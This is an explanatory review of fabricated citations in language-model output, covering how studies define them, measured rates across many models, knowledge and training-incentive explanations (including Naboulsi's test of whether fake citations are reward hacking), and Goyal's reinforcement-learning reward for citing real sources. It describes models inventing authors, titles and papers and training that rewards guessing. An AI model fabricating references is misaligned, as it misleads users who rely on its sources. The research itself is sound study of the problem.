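# Fabricated references in language-model output: training against them or checking for them

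## What counts as a fabricated reference and how often models produce one

A fabricated reference is a citation that identifies no existing work, even if it contains real names or titles. Many researchers call this a hallucinated citation. When people ask for sources, language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may write out authors, title, journal and year in correct form for a paper, court case or web page that does not exist. A developer can train the model to do this less, or someone can run a reference checker, a separate program that looks up each reference in outside records and flags or removes the ones it cannot find. Judging either remedy requires a definition of the error and a baseline rate, and published studies differ on both.

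### An invented reference, field by field

A paper in the main programme of EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, cited an article that does not exist, "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) includes the entry among its examples of faulty references. The entry lists three real researchers in the field, Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, as authors. The journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, is also real, and the volume number, 10, matches the year given, 2022. The page range, 1–15, looks ordinary, so a reader would have to look up the title to discover the error. The link attached to the title opens a different paper, by Clark and colleagues, about a text encoder called Canine.

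Small changes would turn this into other errors. If the EMNLP paper had cited the Canine paper but given its year as 2020, that would be an inaccurate reference, a citation of a real work with a wrong detail. A reader could still find the paper. If it had cited the Canine paper correctly, but after a sentence about chatbots that help people learn Spanish, that would be an unsupported citation, which is worthless to the reader because the paper does not support the claim. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, points out that a database match can show that a paper is real but not that it supports the sentence that cites it.

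Ansari examined 100 fabricated citations from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and classed 66 as total inventions and 27 as partly corrupted, according to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The partly corrupted ones are harder to classify, because one researcher might count a real title with the wrong authors as a fabrication and another might count it as a bad mistake.

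### Where studies draw the line

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University used the simplest rule in a 2026 audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. The team searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for each suspect reference and counted it as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota (*Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). If the reference appeared under a different identifier from the one printed, the team counted it as an error.

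Sakai and colleagues audited references in papers from Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, including EMNLP, and checked each suspect entry by hand. They called a reference hallucinated if they found no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar paper but at least two key attributes, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers, matched no reliable source.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) defines fabrication differently. It treats a wrong year or venue for a real work as a metadata error and counts the reference as real. It counts a real title printed with another real work's authors as fabricated, because the citation describes a work that does not exist.

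Two hard cases pull these rules apart.

| Rule | Real title, authors of another real paper | Right title and authors, wrong venue and page numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | Not fabricated: a search finds the title | Not fabricated: a search finds the title |
| ACL audit | Not fabricated: only one attribute fails | Fabricated: two attributes fail |
| Naboulsi | Fabricated: no such work exists | Not fabricated: a metadata error |

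No two rules agree on both cases. The *Lancet* rule is the easiest to apply and will usually give the lowest count on the same list of references, since almost any reference with a real title passes its title search. The ACL rule can count a careless but traceable entry as a fabrication. Naboulsi's rule comes closest to the plain meaning of "fabrication", but it needs a judge that can tell one kind of mismatch from another, and Naboulsi used a second language model with web search. The choice of rule also changes how reference checkers rank.

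All three rules depend on searchable records, so a real work missing from every index can look the same as a fabricated one. Academic indexes do not cover United States case law, for example. Naboulsi therefore looked up court opinions in CourtListener, a legal database, and recorded those missing from it as unverifiable instead of fabricated.

### Memory, retrieval and training

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. When it cites from memory, meaning with no outside help, it predicts the reference fragment by fragment from patterns it learned in that training. Thousands of documents cite a famous paper in the same form, so a model tends to reproduce the reference correctly. For an obscure paper, it may have learned little more than who writes on such subjects and what their titles sound like.

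Retrieval means fetching documents or records from a database or the web while a model writes an answer or a checker examines one. The model can then copy the title and author list from a fetched record, but it does not always do so. In the experiments in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, models with real search results still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they gave.

Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text. Developers tune the model on sample answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards to produce the assistant that the public uses. Researchers call the model before post-training a base model.

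Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that rises with the number of references encourages different behaviour from one that rises only when the references exist. Both reinforcement learning and tuning on examples can also encourage abstention, or declining to give a reference instead of guessing.

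### Four measures of a checker

A reference checker can miss a fabricated reference, and it can flag a genuine one. Suppose that a checker goes through 1,000 references, 100 of them fabricated, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of references that are fabricated before any checking (here 10%). The detection rate is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of its flags that are correct (90 of 135, or 67%). An inaccurate reference belongs in the genuine row because the work exists. Changing the definition moves references between rows and changes all four numbers.

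A checker's precision also depends on what share of the references are fabricated. If the same checker is given 1,000 references of which 10 are fabricated, it will raise 9 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. If half the references were fabricated, its precision would be 95%. Fabricated references are much rarer than either of these in published papers. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, the *Lancet* team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, about one in 24,000. At that rate, the checker in the table would raise more than a thousand false alarms for every correct flag.

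### Fabrication rates across models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, as Naser (2026) recounts in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. These figures still circulate, but they are out of date. Newer figures, all from models citing from memory, cover far more systems and vary much more.

The widest spread comes from biomedicine. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models from eight developers to supply it. The prompt required title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, and the models had no web search. The test used the same four indexes as the *Lancet* audit and a similar rule, counting a reference as fabricated if its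 title matched no indexed paper. A reference with a real title but no identifier that led to it counted as a partial match.

The models fabricated a reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. They named a real paper with a working identifier in 30.9%, gave a partial match in 12.0%, and declined in 1.7%. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model that never produced a reference with a working identifier. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar spread in a separate test of 13 models, from 14% invalid citations for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan.

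Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in the study, 10.2% of responses, because it declined 52.1% of the prompts. Among the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined and fabricated in 13.0% of its responses, so the references it supplied were more reliable. Whether declining so often is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missing reference is compared with a false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model to decline often, in 14.9% of responses.

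A reference to a real paper can still contain fabricated details. Of the 7,581 references with working identifiers, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of the author lists that could be compared with the record were correct. Typically the model kept the true first author and invented the coauthors. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 supplied real papers about equally often, in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result in the study, and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%.

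So the borrowed-authors case in the table of rules is close to a common failure. If Topaz and colleagues had counted each wrong author list as a fabrication, their overall rate would have risen from 55% to about 70%.

The passages may have been hard. In 50 of the 69, the removed reference was a published fabrication that the researchers had already identified, so most of the prompts came from texts where an earlier author or model had got a reference wrong. The models rarely repeated those fabrications; the references they invented were generally new. Topaz and colleagues reweighted each model's results to a common mix of passages, which had little effect, but that mix still contained the same 50. The comparison between models is more likely than the 55% figure to hold for ordinary biomedical writing.

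Model size mattered more than whether the developer had published the weights. When the test included several sizes of model from one developer, the smallest produced the fewest references with working identifiers. The rate was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick.

### Field, and the trouble with one large audit

Naser asked ten mostly small and mid-sized models for references in four fields, collected 69,557 citations, and looked each one up in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. The share that failed the look-up was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering. He argues that this is because training data include many open-access AI preprints but little from the subscription journals in which structural engineers publish. Models also seem to fabricate more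 references on less familiar topics within a field. Naser cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The failure rates in Naser's audit are much harder to use than the differences between them. By model, the rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 41.7% of all citations failed. But the rate was 55.0% for requests for "seminal" papers and 74.1% for "recent" ones, so something else must have lowered the overall rate. The likely cause is a set of prompts, described in his appendix, in which the models only picked papers from a list he gave them. The overall and per-model rates therefore appear to mix recall with copying, and to understate how often the models failed when they had no list to copy from.

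Naser's matching threshold may also overstate the hallucination rate. Of the citations he labeled hallucinated, 58.3% narrowly missed the threshold. When he had a search-equipped model check 75 of these, it judged 71 to be genuine. Treating all the near misses as real would cut the overall failure rate from 41.7% to about 17%. Only 6.0% of the citations labeled hallucinated bore no resemblance to any indexed work.

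The models Naser tested produced no citations in 3,030 responses to "unprompted" questions, but those prompts told the models not to cite anything. The result shows little more than that they followed the instruction, so it is weak support for Naser's further conclusion that prompts induce fabrication.

### What the prompt does

These objections apply less to the gap between "seminal" and "recent" work, because both requests were tested with the same method and all ten models did worse on recent work. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) found the same weakness with a more controlled experiment. They put 144 research questions to four models under five sets of instructions and looked up the resulting 17,443 references in Crossref and Semantic Scholar. One set of instructions demanded papers from a narrow window of years, typically the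 last five. Another asked for a survey-style synthesis with eight references instead of five. A third forbade the model to claim access to its training documents, which made little difference. The last combined all three. The table gives the percentage of references that the look-up confirmed, then the percentage that it labelled fabricated.

| Model | No constraint | Year window | Survey style | All combined |
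|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 / 15.7 | 11.9 / 34.7 | 47.5 / 16.1 | 10.6 / 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 / 28.1 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 0.5 / 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 / 36.9 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 0.8 / 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 / 44.2 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

Restricting references to a range of publication years more than doubled Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate, and the look-up could confirm almost none of GPT-4o's references. Nearly all the references from both models were still dated within the range, so a check on whether the output followed instructions would have passed them.

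The two numbers in each cell add up to well under 100 because the look-up left 36% to 61% of references unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain. The fabrication rates in the table are therefore too low.

The doubt comes partly from the scoring formula, whose weights affect what counts as a fabricated reference. Title similarity makes up 60% of the score, authors 20%, year 15% and venue 5%, and a reference needs 0.85 to count as existing. A reference with entirely wrong authors but everything else correct scores 0.80 and is classed as unresolved. Under Naser's slightly different weights, the same reference scores 80 out of 100, the minimum to count as confirmed.

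Survey-style prompts helped Claude Sonnet and hurt Qwen. This may be because a broad request lets a model fall back on papers it knows well, provided that it knows enough of them, while a narrow request prevents this. The larger models' collapse under a year window fits this explanation, as do results from newer systems. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without constraints more often led to unsupported claims.

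Among the post-trained models that Naboulsi tested, simply asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a bad citation from 34% to 74%. Bad citations here include unsupported ones as well as fabricated ones. The models were open-weight systems of 8 to 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models.

### Which current models have a measured rate

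Topaz and colleagues tested two of the more recent flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses, so it fabricated in at most 24.2%, and it got every field right in 48.1%. The newest model they tested dates from May 2026, and the other tests described here used older models.

A smaller study, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026), tested Grok-4, GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2026 through their ordinary paid chat interfaces, with browsing switched off. Seifi and Seyfi asked each model for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, and told it not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had written what, checked all 300 references. Grok-4 fabricated 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek-V3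 8%. The share of references with any error, from fabrication to a typing mistake, was 73% for Grok-4, 69% for GPT-5.3 and 23% for DeepSeek-V3.

With only ten references per topic, the results vary widely between topics. Grok-4 fabricated none of its references on raised intracranial pressure but nine of ten on multimodal monitoring. DeepSeek's good result also depends on the task. When Topaz and colleagues asked the related DeepSeek-V3.1 for the one reference that a passage needed, it gave a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of responses. Seifi and Seyfi let the models choose which papers to list, which may explain much of the gap, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

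Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, compared with about 46% for Opus 4.6. Its comparison table also covers false premises, honesty under pressure and missing context, but has no rate for invented references. A score on factual questions is a poor substitute for that rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper about three times in four but got the authors wrong for most of those papers.

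## What causes models to fabricate references

Researchers explain fabricated references in two main ways. The knowledge explanation is that the model never learned the details of a suitable work well enough to reproduce them. The incentive explanation is that training rewarded answers that looked sourced, whether or not the sources existed. Both can be true of the same model, but they call for different remedies. A model that lacks knowledge needs to learn more or look things up, while one with bad incentives could stop fabricating just by leaving references out.

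### References the model never learned well

If missing knowledge is the cause, larger models should cite more accurately, and models of every size should do better on subjects with a large literature. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions by asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics included climate change, with about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, and school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A checker called SourceVerify compared each field of the resulting 8,913 references with outside records. Matching fields raised a reference's score, while contradictory fields and straying from the topic lowered it.

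For 16 models of known size, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters scores about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on a topic with a thousand. A model with 405 billion parameters scores about 0.51 on the smaller topic. Size and topic together account for 60% of the variation in scores. Training must also matter, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and the same-sized Qwen3 8B scored 0.05.

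The smallest models recalled hardly anything. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

But a model has to be far larger to handle obscure literature well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients imply about 33 trillion, and both figures extrapolate far beyond the sizes of the models they fitted.

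The study is correlational, and a count of works in OpenAlex is only a stand-in for the models' training data, which Smith and colleagues could not inspect. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors tested its accuracy.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at individual papers instead of topics. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, GPT-4.1's version matched the true record more closely when the paper had more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Invented papers have no citation count, so this result applies to the accuracy of the details, not the chance of fabrication.

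According to Niimi, recall starts to improve at about 90 citations and becomes nearly verbatim at 1,248. The second threshold is shaky because it is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records, and GPT-4.1 still made mistakes on papers far above it. For example, it gave the right authors for a paper on generative adversarial networks by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, which had 19,612 citations, but gave a title that seems to mix the real one with the title of a survey. A paper's fame may even cause this kind of error if other well-known papers have similar titles and authors.

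Models recall some parts of a reference more easily than others. GPT-4.1 started to get titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations, but coauthors and journals only for papers with about 1,000. Similarly, in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, models typically kept the true first author and invented the rest. Niimi also found no link between citation count and a correct year, and suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was active. The prompt may instead explain the wrong years, because it specified recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. All four of the faulty records that Niimi analyses in detail are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

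Neither study made it easy for a model to decline. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only the list, and Niimi required records in a fixed format, though models could leave an uncertain field blank. So the studies are good evidence about what models can recall, but they can't explain why a model that fails to recall a reference writes one anyway.

### Why a gap becomes an invention

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation, with one part for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training documents. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would be very unlike those documents, so training pushes it towards complete answers.

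Kalai and colleagues then prove that some of those answers must be wrong. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of true statements and randomly chosen plausible falsehoods, and that the model labels a statement true if it assigns it a high enough probability. Then:

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of wrong labels) − (number of true statements ÷ number of plausible false ones) − δ

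The last term, δ, measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the initial stage. The middle term is small for references because each real paper has a great many plausible wrong versions. If the model can only guess whether statements are true or false, it mislabels half of them, and by the formula nearly everything it writes will be false.

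Models do worst on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only the initial stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same is probably true of the coauthors and page numbers of an obscure paper. Kalai and colleagues give an example close to a fabricated reference. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles, all with the wrong year.

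So far this supports the knowledge explanation. The incentive explanation concerns post-training, when a developer could teach the model to admit ignorance. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Any chance above zero makes guessing the better choice, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one with the same knowledge that sometimes abstains. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests also tune them to guess.

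The argument's arithmetic is correct, but benchmark scores are not usually the reward in post-training, and the argument doesn't show how strongly they influence that reward. Human preferences influence it more directly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and the reward model trained on their choices picks up that bias.

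Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that training on preferences has reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise those errors, but they may well reward a reference to a made-up article in a real journal, because they can't tell it from a genuine one without looking it up.

### Naboulsi's test of the incentive explanation

Naboulsi tried to separate the two explanations by experiment, and registered the predictions before querying any model. The study used 900 questions on United States federal case law, medicine and other academic subjects. A third called for well-known works, and a third for real but obscure ones, nearly all cited 2 to 49 times. Naboulsi constructed the rest around works that do not exist, so they had no correct citation.

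A model is unlikely to have memorised the obscure works and cannot have memorised the non-existent ones, so ignorance alone should produce similar behaviour on both. Naboulsi reasoned that if post-training rewards fabrication, fabrication should rise fastest on the obscure works, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

The main test used twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Four came from each of three open-weight families: OLMo 2 13B, Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B. The Tülu 3 models are built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The four checkpoints in each family were the base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates sample answers) and after preference tuning, and the finished model.

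Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first was the bare question, the second asked for at least two academic citations, the third said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs but did not mention sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had at least one fabricated citation, and as clean otherwise. Naboulsi had planned to count unsupported citations as well, but the language model that judged the citations never labeled any as unsupported.

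On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished ones. The next table covers all questions and prompts, and gives the percentage of answers that cited anything, then the percentage with a fabricated citation.

| Family | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3 / 3.3 | 54.9 / 34.1 | 76.1 / 49.4 | 76.3 / 48.9 |
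| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3 / 9.4 | 61.5 / 35.6 | 79.8 / 51.1 | 80.3 / 52.8 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7 / 9.0 | 66.6 / 28.5 | 84.1 / 40.7 | 84.2 / 40.7 |

The prompt had an even clearer effect, because the model's weights stayed the same. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7% and lowered it in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. Longer answers have more room for citations, but that explains only part of the rise in post-trained models, where asking for a long answer produced a rate of about 45%, 28 points lower than asking for citations did.

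Naboulsi corrected these figures after a hand check showed that the automatic look-up had accepted fabricated citations as real. Without the correction, the request for citations raises the rate in post-trained models to 57.2%, and the gap between the two requests shrinks to 12.6 points but stays in the same direction.

Giving models permission to be uncertain had the opposite effect. Across all twelve checkpoints, it cut the fabrication rate from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure works and from 55.0% to 13.9% on questions with no correct citation. This is good evidence that missing knowledge is not the only cause, since the one added sentence contained no information about the literature. However, the share of answers with any citation also fell, from 67.7% to 31.9%.

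Naboulsi also built a small preference model to imitate a careless grader. It used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the format and names looked plausible. When comparing answers from the base and finished versions of OLMo 2, it preferred the finished model's answer 86% of the time. That fell to about 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the grader was rewarding the number of citations.

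I would not put much weight on that experiment, if only because of how the grader learned its preferences. -

Half of its training answers came from post-trained Tülu 3 models, and it appears to have learned to recognise those answers. If so, the result mostly repeats the table's finding that post-trained models cite more. It is not evidence of what any developer's reward favours.

### The missing pattern and the rival explanations

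Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure works, but the results did not support this. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 2.4, and the multiplier for obscure works was only 1.09 times the one for well-known works (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi added three more, which raised the chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). If anything, fabrication rose more slowly on obscure works. This counts against the idea that post-trained models fabricate selectively when a question is hard, though post-training may still make models more likely to cite in general.

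The low rates for base models are also misleading, because base models rarely cite. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers and the finished model in 76.3%. Dividing the second number in each cell of the table by the first gives the approximate share of citing answers that contain a fabrication. This share is 62% for OLMo 2's base model and 64% for the finished one. It is 48% for both versions of Tülu 3 70B, and rises much only for Tülu 3 8B, from 44% to 66%. The comparison is rough, since base and post-trained models may cite in answer to different questions. But it suggests that in two of the three families, post-training mainly made the models cite more often, while an answer with citations remained about as likely to contain a fabrication.

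One of the three added checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, behaved much like a post-trained model. It fabricated references in 47.8% of its answers to bare questions and in 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain the similarity.

Ordinary instruction-following could account for most of these results. Post-training teaches a model to do what the user asks, so a model that is asked for two citations and can recall only one may invent the other, even though nothing in its training rewarded invention. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following. Most of the rise had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates sample answers and its own answers aren't scored, which fits this explanation. Showing that rewards cause fabrication would require training the same model under different rewards and comparing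 the results, which Naboulsi did not do.

The main study included no frontier model. In an earlier pilot on one closed model, Claude Haiku, the request for a long answer raised fabrication more than the request for citations did, the reverse of the main study's result. The size of the citation effect may therefore be quite different in the models most people use.

### Consequences for training and for checking

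Where missing knowledge is the cause, training is a slow remedy. Larger models recall more, but recalling obscure subjects reliably takes a disproportionate increase in size, and no model can recall a paper published after its training data ends. Teaching a model extra facts in post-training may backfire. In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, tuning on new information first lowered a model's hallucination rate and later raised it. Retrieval avoids the problem by supplying the record when it is needed.

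Incentives are easier to change, provided that the model has some internal signal of which references are doubtful, and there is evidence that it does. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B, and it ranked a fabricated citation as more suspect than a real one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. Naboulsi's result comes from one small, compressed model, and it doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Still, training could use this signal, either through rewards that credit abstention or through better sample answers. The sample answers deserve attention because much of the rise came from the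 stage that uses them.

A reference checker examines only the finished reference, so it works the same way whatever the cause of the fabrication, but the cause affects whether the reference can be corrected. When a model has only partly memorised a real paper's details, as GPT-4.1 had in 68 of Niimi's 100 records, a checker that finds the title can fill in the correct details. If the model wrote the reference only because the user asked for one, there may be no paper to find, in which case the checker can only flag or remove the reference. Developers can also run a checker during training to change the incentive to fabricate. A reward that counts references favours models that cite more, even if they invent the references, unless a checker looks the references up first.

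## Rewarding a model for citing sources that exist

If rewards in training can encourage a model to invent references, a different reward should discourage it. The simplest is a score that rises when a cited work exists and falls when it does not. In a Stanford University course project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal (2026) used such a reward to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references from memory. Goyal believes this was the first work to reward a model directly for citing sources that exist. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger or later experiment of this kind.

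This approach does all the look-ups during training, so the finished model can write an answer without a search index or a checker. Retrieval adds time and cost to every answer and can bring in false sources from the web. Goyal hypothesizes that the model already remembers real references but has not been trained to favor them over invented ones. The approach can work only if this is true.

### The training loop

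Each step of Goyal's training used one question about COVID-19 and had five stages:

1. The model writes four answers to the question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A parser collects the entries in each answer's reference list and counts the sentences that have no citation.
3. A checker, which Goyal adapted from Abbonato's *CheckIfExist* (2026), looks up each reference in Crossref and OpenAlex and accepts it if it finds a close enough match.
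4. A formula turns the counts into one score per answer.
5. An update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An answer that scores −1 therefore becomes more likely if the other three average −1.5, and less likely if they average −0.5. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from that question. Early in training, the scores were equal in about 10% of groups for the 8B model and in 35% for a 3B model that Goyal also trained.

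GRPO rewards or penalises the answer as a whole. If an answer with five real references and four invented ones scores above its group's average, the update makes the invented ones more likely too. This effect should average out over many questions, since answers with more invented references tend to score lower, but it probably slows learning.

### Scoring an answer

Goyal's formula is:

score = (valid references − 2 × invalid references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

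Scores can range from −2.1 to 1, and an answer with no references scores −1. The table shows scores for three sample answers of ten sentences each. The reference counts in the first two come from answers about irritable bowel syndrome that Goyal prints, one by the untrained model and one by the trained model. The sentence counts are made up.

| Valid | Invalid | Uncited sentences | Calculation | Score |
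|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 of 10 | (2 − 12) ÷ 8 − 0.02 | −1.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 of 10 | (5 − 8) ÷ 9 − 0 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 | fixed score | −1.00 |

The checker gives the title so much weight that it counts a reference as "valid" if the title is real and the year is right, even if every author is wrong. The reward therefore gives the model little reason to stop inventing coauthors.

### When citing nothing scores higher

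The second answer in the table beats the one with no references, but the first does not. To find the break-even point, suppose that a share p of an answer's references are real. Ignoring the small sentence term, the answer scores:

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is higher than −1 only if p is more than one third. The sentence term can raise the threshold to 37% at most.

Goyal gave answers with no references a score of −1 so that the model could not avoid penalties by citing nothing, but −1 is too high to prevent this for a model this inaccurate. Only 14.5% of the untrained model's references were real, which gives a score of about −1.57. At its best, the trained model reached 23.3%, or about −1.30. It would have scored 0.3 higher by citing nothing, a bigger gain than it made in training. Even for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, which Goyal tested without training, only 31.5% of references were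 real, and it would have scored slightly better with none.

A model can score even higher by citing very little. The formula depends on the share of references that are real and hardly at all on how many there are, so it does best by citing only the one or two papers it is surest of. An answer that cites a single real paper in every sentence gets the full score of 1.

The trained model did neither. Its average number of references rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7 per answer. Goyal does not discuss the break-even point, but the most likely explanation is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model happens to write. If one answer in a thousand left out its references, only about three of the 3,000 answers in the first 750 steps would have done so. Naboulsi found that open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. This supports the explanation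 only indirectly, because a model can leave out references without abstaining. Goyal's training was also short, and GRPO limits how far each update can move the model.

A model that declines more readily, as Claude Opus 4.8 does, might respond to the same reward very differently. Many groups of its answers would include one with no references, and if the model invented most of the references it did give, that answer would often score highest. The model would then probably learn to stop citing, which might be an improvement if it had been inventing three references in four.

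Small changes to the formula greatly shift the break-even point. If the formula deducted 1 point instead of 2 for an invalid reference, even an answer whose references were all invented would score no worse than one without any, apart from the sentence term. People who design rewards to teach abstention set this point deliberately.

### Results on 40 medical questions

Goyal tested the model on 40 medical questions from MedAESQA, a set it had not seen in training, with four answers to each question. Goyal ran the training steps after step 750 twice, once with a learning rate that kept falling and once with a constant one.

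| Training step | Average score | References fabricated | References per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −1.56 | 85.5% | 7.2 |
| 250 | −1.46 | 81.6% | 7.6 |
| 500 | −1.46 | 81.0% | 7.3 |
| 750 | −1.31 | 76.7% | 7.7 |
| 1,000, falling rate | −1.36 | 79.2% | 7.6 |
| 1,000, constant rate | −1.33 | 77.8% | 7.6 |
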